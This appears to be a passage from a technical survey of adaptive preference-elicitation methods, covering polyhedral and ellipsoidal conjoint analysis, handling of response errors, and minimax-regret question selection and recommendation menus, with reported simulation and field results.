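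To choose the next question, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the analytic centers of these polyhedra. It also finds the direction that best lines up with their longest axes, which is an eigenvector problem similar to factor analysis. With 16 questions there are 65,536 polyhedra, too many to process while a respondent waits, so the program works through them in order of weight until it reaches a time limit, which was one second in the field study.

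The same construction can include an *informative prior*, a starting distribution that favors some partworths over others. In the simulations, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia approximated a normal distribution by combining the uniform distribution over the whole set with three boxes of increasing size around the average partworths.

A fixed error rate is inconsistent with the logit model, because it makes mistakes as likely on easy choices as on close ones. The researchers accepted a fixed rate as a first approximation and estimated it from a pretest. Predictions hardly changed over a wide range of values for $\alpha'$, and worsened only when $\alpha'$ implied nearly random answers or almost no mistakes.

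### The 2007 simulations and the wine study

The simulations used four features with four levels each, 1,000 respondents per condition, eight questions per respondent and logit errors. The table gives the error of the estimated partworths as a fraction of the average partworth. All the estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, so the differences between columns are due to the questions.

| Accuracy | Heterogeneity | Orthogonal | Customized | Polyhedral | With error model | With error model and informative prior |
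|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| Low | Low | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.595 |
| High | High | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.487 | 0.448 |
| High | Low | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

Allowing for wrong answers reduced the estimation error in every condition, but never by more than 3 percent. The informative prior reduced it by a further 8 to 11 percent when answers were accurate and by less than 3 percent when they were not. Most of the improvement thus came from knowing roughly what people want rather than from allowing for mistakes. The simulation built this prior from the true distribution of partworths, which a company would have to estimate.

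The field study tested how well the choice-based polyhedral methods predict real choices, which nobody had done before. A closure manufacturer and several American wineries wanted to know whether customers would accept screw caps on good wine. In late 2004, the researchers recruited 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each respondent answered two sets of questions about wines that varied in closure, type, origin, winery and price, and a different method designed each set. Respondents then ranked six cases of wine, with a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case worth \$100. (For legal reasons, the Australians could not win real wine.)

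The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings:

| Comparison | Respondents | Adaptive questions | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral or orthogonal | 527 in Australia and New Zealand | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral or customized | Australia and New Zealand | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral or customized | United States | 0.300 | 0.293 |

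The advantage of the polyhedral questions was significant only at the 7 percent level in the first comparison. In the second, it was significant only at the 6 percent level over all countries, but $p$ was below 0.02 outside the United States.

These results favor adaptive questions but do not show that error modeling helps, because none of the planned comparisons was between the probabilistic method and the original one. Because of a programming error, 204 Australians were assigned to that comparison. The probabilistic method did better, but the sample was too small for a significant result. Adding the error model to analytic-center estimation raised its average correlation from 0.350 to 0.366, which was not significant either. Hierarchical Bayes did better than both, with 0.411.

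The choice of questions affected the commercial forecast. With a \$10 discount, screw-cap wines would capture 44.3 percent of the American premium market based on answers to the customized questions, and 39.8 percent based on answers to the probabilistic polyhedral ones.

### Fitting the answers instead of obeying them

Abernethy and colleagues replace the set of candidates with a penalty for each candidate. Let $z_i$ be the attributes of the chosen product minus those of the rejected one in question $i$. After $n$ questions, the estimate is the vector $w$ that minimizes

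$$\sum_{i=1}^n (1 - z_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

The first term is small if the chosen products are better than the rejected ones by about 1, a number that only sets the scale. The second term, which statisticians call regularization, favors small partworths and so keeps the estimate from changing to fit every answer. The researchers set $\lambda = 1/n$, so the second term matters less as answers accumulate.

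No answer rules out any candidate utility function under this formula. If a person answers the same question once each way, the two penalties add up to $(1 - z\cdot w)^2 + (1 + z\cdot w)^2 = 2 + 2(z \cdot w)^2$. This sum is smallest when the two products have equal utility, which is a reasonable conclusion about someone who chose each of them once.

The algorithm uses the curvature of the penalty around its minimum to choose the next question. In a direction where the penalty is flat, very different partworths fit the answers almost equally well, so the algorithm looks for the flattest direction $z$ with $z \cdot \hat w = 0$, where $\hat w$ is the current estimate. This condition makes the question balanced, and the flattest direction replaces the longest axis of the polyhedron.

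For this penalty, the curvature matrix is $2(Z^{\mathsf T}Z + \lambda I)$, where the rows of $Z$ are the differences $z_i$. Reversing an answer changes the sign of $z_i$ but does not change $Z^{\mathsf T}Z$. So when attributes can take any value, a mistake can affect the next question only by shifting $\hat w$. In the polyhedral method, a mistake also changes the shape of the set.

Abernethy and colleagues also show that polyhedral estimation is a limiting case of regularized estimation, in which $\lambda$ goes to zero and the fit to the answers gets infinite weight.

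In their simulations, the new questions did better than polyhedral ones in 10 of 12 combinations of respondents and estimation methods, including all six with high response error. With hierarchical Bayes estimation, the average improvement was 11.9 percent when response error was high and 2.9 percent when it was low. The new questions beat both fixed questionnaires in only three of the six combinations with high response error. They did worst relative to the fixed questionnaires when response error was high and people had similar tastes, since one good questionnaire then suits everyone.

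The researchers then ran an online experiment on digital cameras, randomly assigning 500 people to four kinds of questionnaire. Each person answered 16 questions that each showed four cameras, then answered four test questions and finally ranked six cameras. The new questions gave the best predictions in 8 of 12 comparisons, and none of the rival questionnaires did significantly better on any measure. The groups of 125 people were too small to detect small differences.

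### Allowing a limited number of reversals

Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair proposed a method in 2013 that keeps a feasible set but does not require candidates to fit every answer. As Sauré and Vielma restate it in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2019), the analyst picks a fraction $\rho$ and, after $k$ answers, keeps every candidate that contradicts at most $\rho k$ of them.

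A computer can represent this set with one binary variable $\delta_i$ per answer, equal to 1 if the analyst reverses the answer and 0 otherwise. For a large enough constant $M$, the conditions are

$$-M\delta_i \;\le\; z_i \cdot v \;\le\; M(1 - \delta_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^k \delta_i \le \rho k.$$

If $\delta_i = 0$, the chosen product must be at least as good as the rejected one, and if $\delta_i = 1$, it must be no better. Optimizing over the set these constraints define is a mixed-integer program, because only some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

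The set contains the true partworths if the person makes no more mistakes than $\rho$ allows, whatever the probability of a mistake. But allowing for mistakes makes the set shrink more slowly. If the analyst allows one reversal in the laptop example, two correct answers leave half of the starting triangle instead of a quarter. If the shopper answers query 2 wrongly, no point of the triangle contradicts both answers, so the two questions eliminate nothing.

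The analyst can keep the set smaller by choosing a lower $\rho$, but this delays the protection against mistakes. With $\rho = 1/8$, the method allows no reversals before the eighth answer, so an early mistake still excludes the true partworths until then. At the eighth answer the set can grow, because the method readmits candidates that contradict only one answer. After 16 answers the method allows two reversals, but a person who errs 10 percent of the time will make more than two mistakes in about one in five questionnaires of this length.

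The set is also a union of many polyhedra, one for each choice of answers to reverse, so it has no simple center or longest axis. Bertsimas and O'Hair calculate a generalized analytic center $c$ and choose the products $x$ and $y$ that minimize $|(x-y)\cdot c| / \|x-y\|$. This makes the question as balanced as possible but does nothing to keep the set from becoming long and thin.

### Replacing the polyhedron with an ellipsoid

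Of the methods discussed so far, the one by Sauré and Vielma gives the most precise account of how balance should trade off against other goals. It starts with a normal distribution over partworths, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most plausible candidates form a *credibility ellipsoid*,

$$(\beta - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\beta - \mu) \le r,$$

where $\beta$ is a vector of partworths and the analyst picks $r$ so that the ellipsoid contains, for example, 90 percent of the probability. In the polyhedral method, an ellipsoid was only a device for approximating the shape of the set. Here it replaces the set.

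Answers follow the logit model with $k = 1$. The partworths don't have to sum to a fixed number, so their size determines how accurate the answers are. Someone with large partworths has large differences in utility between options and makes few mistakes.

After an answer, Bayes' rule gives a distribution that is no longer normal, so the method replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Calculating these usually requires integrals over all the partworths at once, which is too slow for a live survey. Here, one-dimensional integrals are enough, however many partworths there are, because the probability of an answer depends on the partworths only through the difference in utility $(x-y)\cdot\beta$ between the two products. The center of the ellipsoid moves toward the side that the person chose. In coordinates where the ellipsoid is a ball, the ball becomes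 flatter in the direction perpendicular to the cut. Later answers can bring a candidate that fell outside the ellipsoid back in.

The method chooses questions to minimize the expected *D-error*, $\det(\Sigma)^{1/d}$, after the next answer. With $d = 2$, this is proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, while market researchers usually set $d$ to the number of partworths. Sauré and Vielma prove that the result depends on the question through only two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the difference in utility:

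$$m = (x-y)\cdot\mu, \qquad s = \sqrt{(x-y)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,(x-y)}.$$

The expected D-error is the current D-error multiplied by a function $g(m,s)$. The table gives $g$ for $d = 2$, where it is the expected share of the ellipsoid's volume that remains.

| Mean difference $m$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (balanced) | 91% | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 95% | 84% | 71% |

Both of the polyhedral method's main criteria follow from this function. Choice balance means $m$ is zero, which is best for a given $s$. For product differences of a given length, $s$ is largest when the cut is perpendicular to the ellipsoid's longest axis, which is post-choice symmetry. When a question cannot satisfy both criteria, the function determines which one matters more. In the table, an unbalanced question with $s = 4$ leaves 71 percent of the volume, while a balanced one with $s = 2$ leaves 80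 percent.

The function also explains why the fast, light laptop was a better one to compare with the battery laptop than the middling one. Doubling the differences between the products doubles $s$ without moving the cut. The gain is limited, however, because the remaining volume never falls below 60 percent, even as $s$ grows and mistakes become rare. A polyhedron would keep only half, but an ellipsoid keeps more because it fits a normal distribution cut in half only loosely.

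The remaining problem is to find the best pair of products. With 12 features that a product either has or lacks, there are 4,096 products and more than 8 million pairs. Sauré and Vielma write the search as a mixed-integer program. The mean $m$ is linear in the binary variables that describe the two products. The variance $s^2$ contains products of these variables, such as $x_ix_j$, and the program replaces each with a new binary variable $X_{ij}$ that satisfies

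$$X_{ij} \le x_i, \qquad X_{ij} \le x_j, \qquad X_{ij} \ge x_i + x_j - 1.$$

These inequalities force $X_{ij}$ to equal 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The program also replaces $g$ with flat pieces over an 8-by-8 grid, so the whole-number requirement is the only part that isn't linear. On a 2012 desktop computer, the program took an average of 0.19 seconds to choose a question when partworths were small and 0.29 seconds when they were large.

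Earlier Bayesian methods also chose the question with the lowest expected D-error, but they had to compute multidimensional integrals and evaluate candidate questions one by one. The ellipsoidal method is a fast approximation to them, but it is still myopic because it chooses each question as if it were the last.

### Four methods under different error rates

Sauré and Vielma compared their method with the original polyhedral method, the probabilistic one and the robust one by Bertsimas and O'Hair. They simulated 100 people in each of four conditions. Each person had 12 partworths and answered 16 two-product questions. The average partworth was 0.5 in the low-accuracy conditions and 1.5 in the high-accuracy ones. All four methods started from the same ellipsoid.

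The table shows the percentage of choices that the estimates predicted correctly in 100 further questions, where guessing would give 50 percent. The first number in each cell uses the method's own estimate. The second uses a full Bayesian estimate, which the researchers calculated for each person from the questions and answers that the method had collected.

| Accuracy | Heterogeneity | Ellipsoidal | Polyhedral | Probabilistic polyhedral | Robust |
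|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 83 / 83 | 73 / 78 | 74 / 78 | 71 / 77 |
| Low | High | 82 / 82 | 74 / 76 | 76 / 77 | 66 / 75 |
| High | Low | 89 / 89 | 83 / 86 | 84 / 87 | 82 / 87 |
| High | High | 87 / 87 | 84 / 84 | 83 / 83 | 76 / 82 |

The ellipsoidal method did best in every condition, and its advantage was largest when people made many mistakes. Better estimation accounts for part of the advantage. In the first row, the ellipsoidal method beat the polyhedral method by 10 percentage points, but applying Bayesian estimation to the answers to the polyhedral questions halved this difference. The remaining 5 points came from better questions. With Bayesian estimates for both methods, eight ellipsoidal questions gave about as small an error in the partworths as 16 polyhedral ones in three of the four conditions.

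The two earlier remedies, the probabilistic and robust methods, were disappointing. When accuracy and heterogeneity were both low, both methods' estimates became less accurate between the 4th question and the 16th. With Bayesian estimates, either method's questions were at most one point better than the original polyhedral questions, and sometimes worse.

The ellipsoidal method's own estimates did not predict market shares more accurately. After four questions in the first condition, their average error was 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the polyhedral method. But when Bayesian estimates were used for all methods, the ellipsoidal questions generally led to the most accurate market share predictions too.

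These simulations favor the ellipsoidal method because the simulated people had normally distributed partworths and made logit errors, exactly as the method assumes, while its rivals modeled errors differently or not at all. When Sauré and Vielma tested a prior with the wrong mean, the ellipsoidal method still did best on most measures, but it could start slowly. With hierarchical Bayes estimation, it predicted 79 percent of choices after four questions, compared with 83 percent for the probabilistic polyhedral method. After 16 questions, it predicted 88 percent, compared with 86. The paper reports no experiments with real people. A company without a good prior would first need a pretest to estimate one.

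### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent research has continued to move from cutting sets to fitting answers. Jiaxin Wei and Jia Liu's 2025 paper on recommending investment funds estimates the partworths directly by optimization. According to Wei and colleagues, the objective function carries over the information from earlier questions, so the method doesn't keep a set of candidates to cut.

Chen and Liu assume that a person choosing between lotteries adds Gumbel noise to the expected utility of each one, and they look for the utility curve that makes the observed choices most likely. The curve must rise with the amount of money, be concave and have a limited slope, but it does not have to follow a particular formula. Its lowest and highest values are set to 0 and 1, which fixes the scale of utility, so the same calculation can estimate how noisy the person's answers are. If the lotteries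 have finitely many outcomes, the problem is a convex program, which a computer can solve reliably.

Chen and Liu also bound the largest vertical gap between the estimated and true curves after a finite number of answers. Under certain conditions on the lotteries, the estimate converges to the true curve despite wrong answers, which the polyhedral method cannot achieve. The conditions could help an analyst design informative lotteries, but the method does not choose the next question. The numerical tests use a simulated investor.

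The method of Wei and colleagues assumes error-free answers. They note that mistakes may be more likely with their lotteries, because these can have many outcomes. They suggest combining their cuts with a probabilistic model of the answers, but have not yet done so.

### Sets without certain exclusions

If each answer has some chance of being wrong, answers can make a candidate more or less likely, but no finite number of answers can exclude it for certain. Restrictions that the analyst imposes before the first question can still exclude candidates. For example, Chen and Liu's method rules out any curve that falls as the amount of money rises, whatever the person answers.

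Much of the geometry remains useful when some answers are wrong. A question still corresponds to a cut, and the best cuts pass near the center and across the longest axis. The robust method keeps a feasible set in the strict sense, but its guarantee depends on the number of mistakes staying within a limit, which the analyst cannot check.

When answers can be wrong, it is harder to preserve conclusions that hold for every remaining candidate. After two correct answers, laptop X was better than laptop Y for every weight vector in the shopper's feasible set. If the shopper errs 10 percent of the time, the same answers and a uniform prior give X only a 92 percent chance of being better. An analyst who wants a guarantee can apply the worst-case test to a credibility region instead, but must first decide how much probability to leave outside it. With a 90 percent region, the true weights will lie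 outside about one time in ten, even if the model of the person's mistakes is right.

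## Minimax regret and standard gambles

The methods described so far are designed to determine the utility function. An adviser who only has to recommend one option can often stop asking questions sooner, and the best next question then depends on which options are available.

### What an analyst can decide from the set

Suppose a shop sells three laptops: the battery laptop, X = $(0,1,0)$; the fast, light laptop, Y = $(1,0,1)$; and a compromise, Z = $(0.6,0.6,0.2)$. (X and Y stood for other laptops earlier.) Their utilities at the corners of the triangle that remains after the shopper's two answers are:

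| Weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every remaining candidate utility function and better for some. X dominates Y, so the analyst can drop Y. Neither X nor Z dominates the other, because Z is better at the last corner and X is better at the other two.

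An option $x$ is *potentially optimal* if it is best for at least one candidate. To test this, the analyst uses a linear program to search for feasible weights $v$ with $v \cdot x \ge v \cdot x'$ for every rival $x'$. X and Z pass. Y also passes, but only because it ties with X for some weights, such as those at the first corner.

Several options can remain after the analyst checks for dominance and potential optimality, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. One rule is to pick the option with the highest *worst-case utility*, which takes one linear program per option to compute. The worst-case utilities are 0.5 for X, 0.4 for Z and 0 for Y, so the rule selects X. The weakness of this rule is that it doesn't compare options under the same weights. An option may have low utility under some weights when no other option does better, in which case the person loses nothing by choosing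 it.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with what the person could have had instead. Leonard Savage described it in 1951 as a rule for decisions under uncertainty about the state of the world. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, apply it to uncertainty about the utility function and define it in three steps. For a feasible set $U$, the pairwise regret of recommending $x$ when $x'$ was available is

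$$R(x, x', U) = \max_{u \in U}\,[\,u(x') - u(x)\,].$$

The maximum regret of $x$ is its regret against the worst rival, and the minimax regret of the set is the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves:

$$MR(x, U) = \max_{x'} R(x, x', U), \qquad MMR(U) = \min_x MR(x, U).$$

For linear utilities, each pairwise regret is a linear program. To find the regret of X against Z, the analyst maximizes $0.6v_1 - 0.4v_2 + 0.2v_3$ over nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and have $v_2 \ge \tfrac12$. The maximum is 0.1, at the corner $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. A menu of $n$ options requires $n(n-1)$ such programs, which here gives six numbers:

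| Recommendation | Regret against X | Regret against Y | Regret against Z | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 1 | – | 0.6 | 1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.4 |

The analyst recommends X, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best available laptop. The table also shows dominance, because a pairwise regret of zero or less means that the recommended option is at least as good as the rival under every candidate utility function.

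The two rules agree about the laptops but can disagree in other cases. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with five products and two attributes. The first attribute has an unknown weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the second has weight $1-w$.

| Product | Scores | Best for some $w$? | Worst-case utility | Maximum regret |
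|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.35, 0.68) | Yes | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | (0, 0.75) | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.3) | No | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Worst-case utility selects product 1, while minimax regret selects product 5, which is not the best product for any value of $w$ but is never very far behind the best. Discarding every product that cannot be optimal would therefore eliminate the minimax-regret choice. Discarding dominated products is safe, because whatever dominates them has no more regret, and removing them does not change the maximum regret of the remaining products.

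### A question that settles the choice

In the laptop example, the remaining regret comes from the possibility that the shopper prefers Z to X, so the analyst can ask which of the two the shopper prefers. Either answer reduces minimax regret to zero. If the shopper chooses X, then X is the best of the three under every remaining candidate utility function, since it dominates Y. If the shopper chooses Z, then Z is at least as good as X and therefore as Y.

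The cut between X and Z runs close to one corner of the triangle and leaves 90 percent of the area on one side, so an analyst who wanted to shrink the set would not ask this question. The table compares it with the two earlier questions, whose cuts pass through the centroid.

| Query 3 | Largest share of area that can remain | Largest minimax regret that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pure speed or pure lightness | 50% | 0.1 |
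| Battery laptop or all-round laptop | 56% | 0.1 |
| X or Z | 90% | 0 |

With the true weights $(0.15, 0.6, 0.25)$, the shopper gets a utility of 0.6 from X and 0.5 from Z, and so chooses X. The weight of speed can still be anything up to 0.4, and the weight of lightness anything up to 0.5. The analyst has learned little about the shopper but can recommend X with no possible loss. If the shop later adds a fourth laptop, however, regret may rise again, and the analyst will know less about the shopper's weights than one who had halved the set of candidates.

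### Standard gambles as bounds

In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier studied how to choose questions that lower regret. In their setting, an adviser picks one of finitely many decisions, such as medical treatments, and each decision leads to outcomes with known probabilities. The adviser doesn't know the outcomes' utilities, which each lie between 0 and 1.

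The adviser asks yes-or-no standard gambles, each of which bounds the utility of one outcome, so the feasible set is always a box. This makes pairwise regret easy to compute. If decision $d$ gives outcome $i$ probability $p_i$ and its rival $d'$ gives it $p'_i$, the regret of $d$ against $d'$ is the largest value of

$$\sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\,u_i.$$

The adviser can maximize the sum over a box without a linear program by setting $u_i$ to its upper bound if the rival makes outcome $i$ more likely and to its lower bound if the rival makes it less likely.

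The adviser still has to choose both an outcome and a probability $\lambda$ for the gamble, and there are infinitely many values of $\lambda$. Wang and Boutilier show that the adviser needs to check only a limited number of them, because the minimax regret remaining after each answer is a monotonic, piecewise linear function of $\lambda$. If the person prefers the gamble, the outcome's utility is at most $\lambda$, and the remaining regret never falls as $\lambda$ increases. If the person prefers the sure outcome, the remaining regret never rises. The computation for each question grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and the square of the number of decisions.

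Wang and Boutilier compare three ways of scoring a question. *Maximin improvement* uses the reduction in regret after the less helpful answer. *Maximum average improvement* averages the reductions for the two answers, and *maximum expected improvement* weights them by the probability of each answer, assuming utilities are uniformly distributed within the box.

Suppose a patient can have one of three treatments, each with a different, certain outcome, and the adviser knows only that the three utilities lie between 0 and 1. Minimax regret is 1, because any treatment might be worth 0 while another is worth 1. The adviser considers asking the patient to compare the first outcome with a standard gamble that gives an outcome of utility 1 with probability $\lambda$ and an outcome of utility 0 otherwise. If the patient prefers the first outcome, the first treatment is worth at least $\lambda$ and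 minimax regret falls to $1-\lambda$. If the patient prefers the gamble, minimax regret stays at 1.

| Criterion | Score of the question | Best $\lambda$ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin improvement | 0 | None | The adviser stops without asking anything |
| Maximum average improvement | $\lambda/2$ | 1 | The adviser asks a question with a foregone answer, learns nothing and asks it again |
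| Maximum expected improvement | $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ | 1/2 | Regret halves if the patient prefers the sure outcome |

If the patient prefers the gamble, the answer does not reduce regret, but it lets the adviser ask the same question about the second outcome, and regret will then fall to 1/2 whichever way the patient answers. An adviser who asked only questions guaranteed to reduce regret immediately would not have asked the first one.

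Stalling is thus a defect of some ways of choosing questions, and Wang and Boutilier prove that expected improvement avoids it. As long as minimax regret is positive, some question has positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the best question reduces regret. The assumed distribution affects only the choice of questions, so the bound on the loss remains valid even if the distribution is wrong, though the adviser may then need more questions to reach a given bound.

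In the experiments, the adviser was a bidding agent in simultaneous auctions, with a low, medium or high bid for each good. With three goods there were 27 decisions and 8 outcomes, since the person might want some goods only in combination. Over 40 simulated users, the expected improvement strategy brought the average regret bound below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. The average improvement strategy still had a bound of 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than choosing questions at random. The maximin improvement strategy stalled after at most five questions in every run, with an average bound of 0.8.

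Expected improvement also did best with four goods (81 decisions and 16 outcomes), and it beat random questions in a flight-booking problem with 20 flights and 64 outcomes. When the simulated travelers' utilities clustered around typical values and the adviser had a rough model of this, the adviser recommended the best flight within four questions in every run. Regret also fell quickly when the adviser wrongly assumed a uniform distribution.

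### Billions of possible products

Boutilier and colleagues extended the approach to products that customers configure from many features. Their car-rental problem has 26 attributes and about 62 billion combinations (not all feasible), too many for a table of pairwise regrets.

They keep the number of unknowns small by assuming *generalized additive* utility, which is a sum over small groups of attributes that may overlap. For houses, one group might contain yard size and the presence of a fence, and another the presence of a fence and of a pool. Ordinary additive utility is the special case in which each group has one attribute. It cannot represent the preference shown by the coin tosses between fast red cars and slow grey ones, but generalized additive utility can if one group contains both speed and color.

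If the analyst has separate bounds on the utility of each combination within a group, pairwise regret is a sum over groups. Each group in which the two products differ adds the rival's upper bound minus the recommended product's lower bound, while a group in which they are identical adds nothing, however uncertain its utility. Finding the worst rival for a given product is then an integer program whose size depends on the number of group utilities rather than the number of products.

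To find the product with the smallest maximum regret, Boutilier and colleagues use *constraint generation*:

1. The analyst starts with a short list of rivals, perhaps only one.
2. An integer program finds the product with the smallest regret against the listed rivals. This regret is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.
3. Another integer program finds the worst rival for that product among all feasible products. The product's regret against it is an upper bound.
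4. If the bounds are equal, the product is optimal. Otherwise the analyst adds the new rival to the list and returns to step 2.

In the three-laptop example, an analyst who lists only Z as a rival would first choose Z, which has a regret of 0 against that list. Z's worst rival on the full menu is X, against which it has a regret of 0.4. After adding X to the list, the analyst chooses X, which has a regret of 0.1 against both the list and the full menu. For a rental-car problem with 62 billion combinations, the procedure needed only 63 rivals and took 15 seconds. For a real-estate problem with 48 million combinations, it needed seven rivals and took half a second.

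Boutilier and colleagues then compared rules for choosing questions. All the questions ask whether a group utility is above the midpoint of its current range, which the analyst can phrase as a local standard gamble. The rules differ in which utility they pick:

| Rule | The analyst asks about the widest range among |
|---|---|
| Halve largest gap | All group utilities |
| Most uncertain | Those in the feasible product whose total utility has the widest range |
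| Current solution | Those in the minimax-regret product and its worst rival |
| Optimistic–pessimistic | Those in the product with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility |

They also tested a "second-best" rule, which selects questions meant to show either that the product with the highest possible utility is optimal or that its highest possible utility is lower than it seemed. On small problems, they could compute the regret after each possible answer to every midpoint question and ask the question that reduced regret most on average.

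Halving the largest gap has the strongest guarantee. With $n$ group utilities, $n\log_2(m/\epsilon)$ questions bring minimax regret down to $\epsilon$ or less, where $m$ is the sum of each group's widest initial range. This is the earlier strategy of halving every range, which Boutilier and colleagues describe as a special case of the polyhedral method in which the polyhedra are boxes. The guarantee is loose for large models. With 150 unknowns, reducing the regret bound from $m$ to $m/16$ can take 600 questions.

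The current-solution rule lacks such a guarantee but did much better in simulations. On the car problem, it lowered average minimax regret from about 18 percent of the best product's utility to under 2 percent in 80 questions, and to almost zero in 160. On the real-estate problem, it lowered regret from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap did poorly with cars because it asked about combinations that no feasible car has. The second-best rule barely reduced regret. On the small problems, the current-solution and optimistic–pessimistic rules did almost as well as the exhaustive method.

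Exact computation for the current-solution rule took 83 seconds per question on the car problem. Stopping after five seconds made no visible difference to the quality of the questions. The optimistic–pessimistic rule did almost as well. It took only a tenth of a second, because it doesn't need to compute minimax regret to choose a question.

These comparisons used 45 simulated users per problem, all of whom answered correctly. Eighty questions about gambles would also be far too many for someone renting a car, although Boutilier and colleagues consider such numbers reasonable for high-stakes decisions.

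The current-solution rule adapts naturally to comparisons. The analyst asks the person to compare the minimax-regret product with its worst rival, which in the laptop example means comparing X and Z. If the person prefers the minimax-regret product, its regret against that rival falls to zero. If the person prefers the rival, regret may not fall at once, but the answer usually rules out many candidates. Unless regret is already zero, each product is better than the other for some remaining candidate, so neither answer can contradict earlier ones. Boutilier and colleagues did not test this version.

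### Questions about a few attributes

When groups share attributes, the utility of a single group is not uniquely determined. Suppose a house's utility is $f_1(\text{yard}, \text{fence}) + f_2(\text{fence}, \text{pool})$. Adding 5 to $f_1$ and subtracting 5 from $f_2$ whenever there is a fence leaves the utility of every house unchanged. The question "Is $f_1$ above 10 for a large fenced yard?" therefore has no definite answer.

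*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) solves this by choosing a reference level for each attribute. To ask about the yard and fence, the analyst fixes the pool at its reference level, perhaps "no pool", because the pool shares a group with the fence. The person assumes everything else is equal. The best combination of yard and fence then has a local value of 1, the worst has 0, and the others lie in between.

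People have trouble considering more than about five or six attributes at once, so the analyst can ask *local* questions, which involve only a few. There are two kinds. In a local comparison, a person might choose between a large yard without a fence and a small one with a fence. In a local bound question, which is a standard gamble, the person chooses between one such combination and a lottery over the best and worst combinations.

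Local values do not measure how much the yard and fence matter relative to, say, the kitchen, so the analyst also needs *anchor* questions about complete houses. In each of these houses, one group of attributes is at its best or worst and all other attributes are at their reference levels, which gives only two houses per group. The analyst can ask how these houses compare with each other or with a lottery over the best and worst houses overall.

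A group's contribution to utility is its scale, which comes from the anchor questions, multiplied by a combination of its local values. Since both factors are unknown, regret is no longer linear. But if each restriction on local values involves only one group, the analyst can first use a small linear program to find the largest local difference in each group. A standard reformulation then turns the rest of the calculation into an integer linear program.

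Braziunas and Boutilier tested several mixtures of questions on a car-rental model with 13 groups and 378 unknowns, and on a list of 186 apartments. They adapted the current-solution rule to score each question by how much it could reduce the regret between the recommended product and its worst rival. For the cars, every mixture except local comparisons alone reduced regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions, then fell behind. Only the mixtures with anchor questions reduced regret to zero.

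An analyst could therefore begin with easy comparisons, move on to local gambles, and ask about complete products only if the decision requires a very tight bound. The 20 users in each test were again simulated, so the results do not measure how much easier people find the local questions.

### Menus that both recommend and ask

An online shop often shows several products at once. The customer may buy one, or may click on one and continue browsing, in which case the click indicates which product they prefer. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under minimax regret, the same menu can both offer products the customer is likely to want and provide an informative comparison.

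As a recommendation, a menu $S$ is good if the customer will find something close to the best product on it, whatever their utility function. Its *setwise maximum regret* is

$$SMR(S, U) = \max_{u \in U}\Big[\max_{y} u(y) - \max_{x \in S} u(x)\Big],$$

where $y$ ranges over all products. As a question, the menu is good if the shop can make a good single recommendation after the customer's choice. If $U_x$ contains the candidates for which $x$ is the best product on the menu, the worst-case regret after the answer is

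$$WR(S, U) = \max_{x \in S} MMR(U_x).$$

By the theorem, the menu of a given size with the smallest setwise regret also has the smallest regret after the answer, and the two values are equal.

The proof has two parts. First, a menu is at least as good a question as it is a recommendation, because the shop can recommend whichever product the customer chooses. Second, the shop can turn any menu into a new one by replacing each product with the one it would recommend if the customer chose that product. A customer who picks freely from the new menu does at least as well as one who answers the old question and receives the shop's recommendation. The new menu is therefore at least as good a recommendation as the old one was a question, so no menu is a better question than the best recommendation menu.

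The five-product example has a minimax regret of 0.5 before the shop asks anything. The table shows three of the ten possible pairs:

| Menu | Regret if the customer takes a product from it | Regret after the choice, used as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Products 1 and 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Products 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Products 4 and 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Products 1 and 4 are the best pair both to recommend and to ask about. Each has a high maximum regret alone, but they suit different customers. Products 1 and 2 are an equally good question but a slightly worse recommendation, so the converse of the theorem is false. The current-solution rule would compare products 4 and 5, because product 5 is the best single recommendation and product 4 is the alternative that gives it its maximum regret. This pair is nearly as good a question as the best pair but a much worse recommendation.

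Finding the best menu can take a lot of computation, since the number of menus of size $k$ grows like the $k$th power of the number of products. To reduce the computation, the shop can start with any menu and repeat the replacement step from the proof until the setwise regret stops falling. No step raises the regret, but the final menu may not be the best one.

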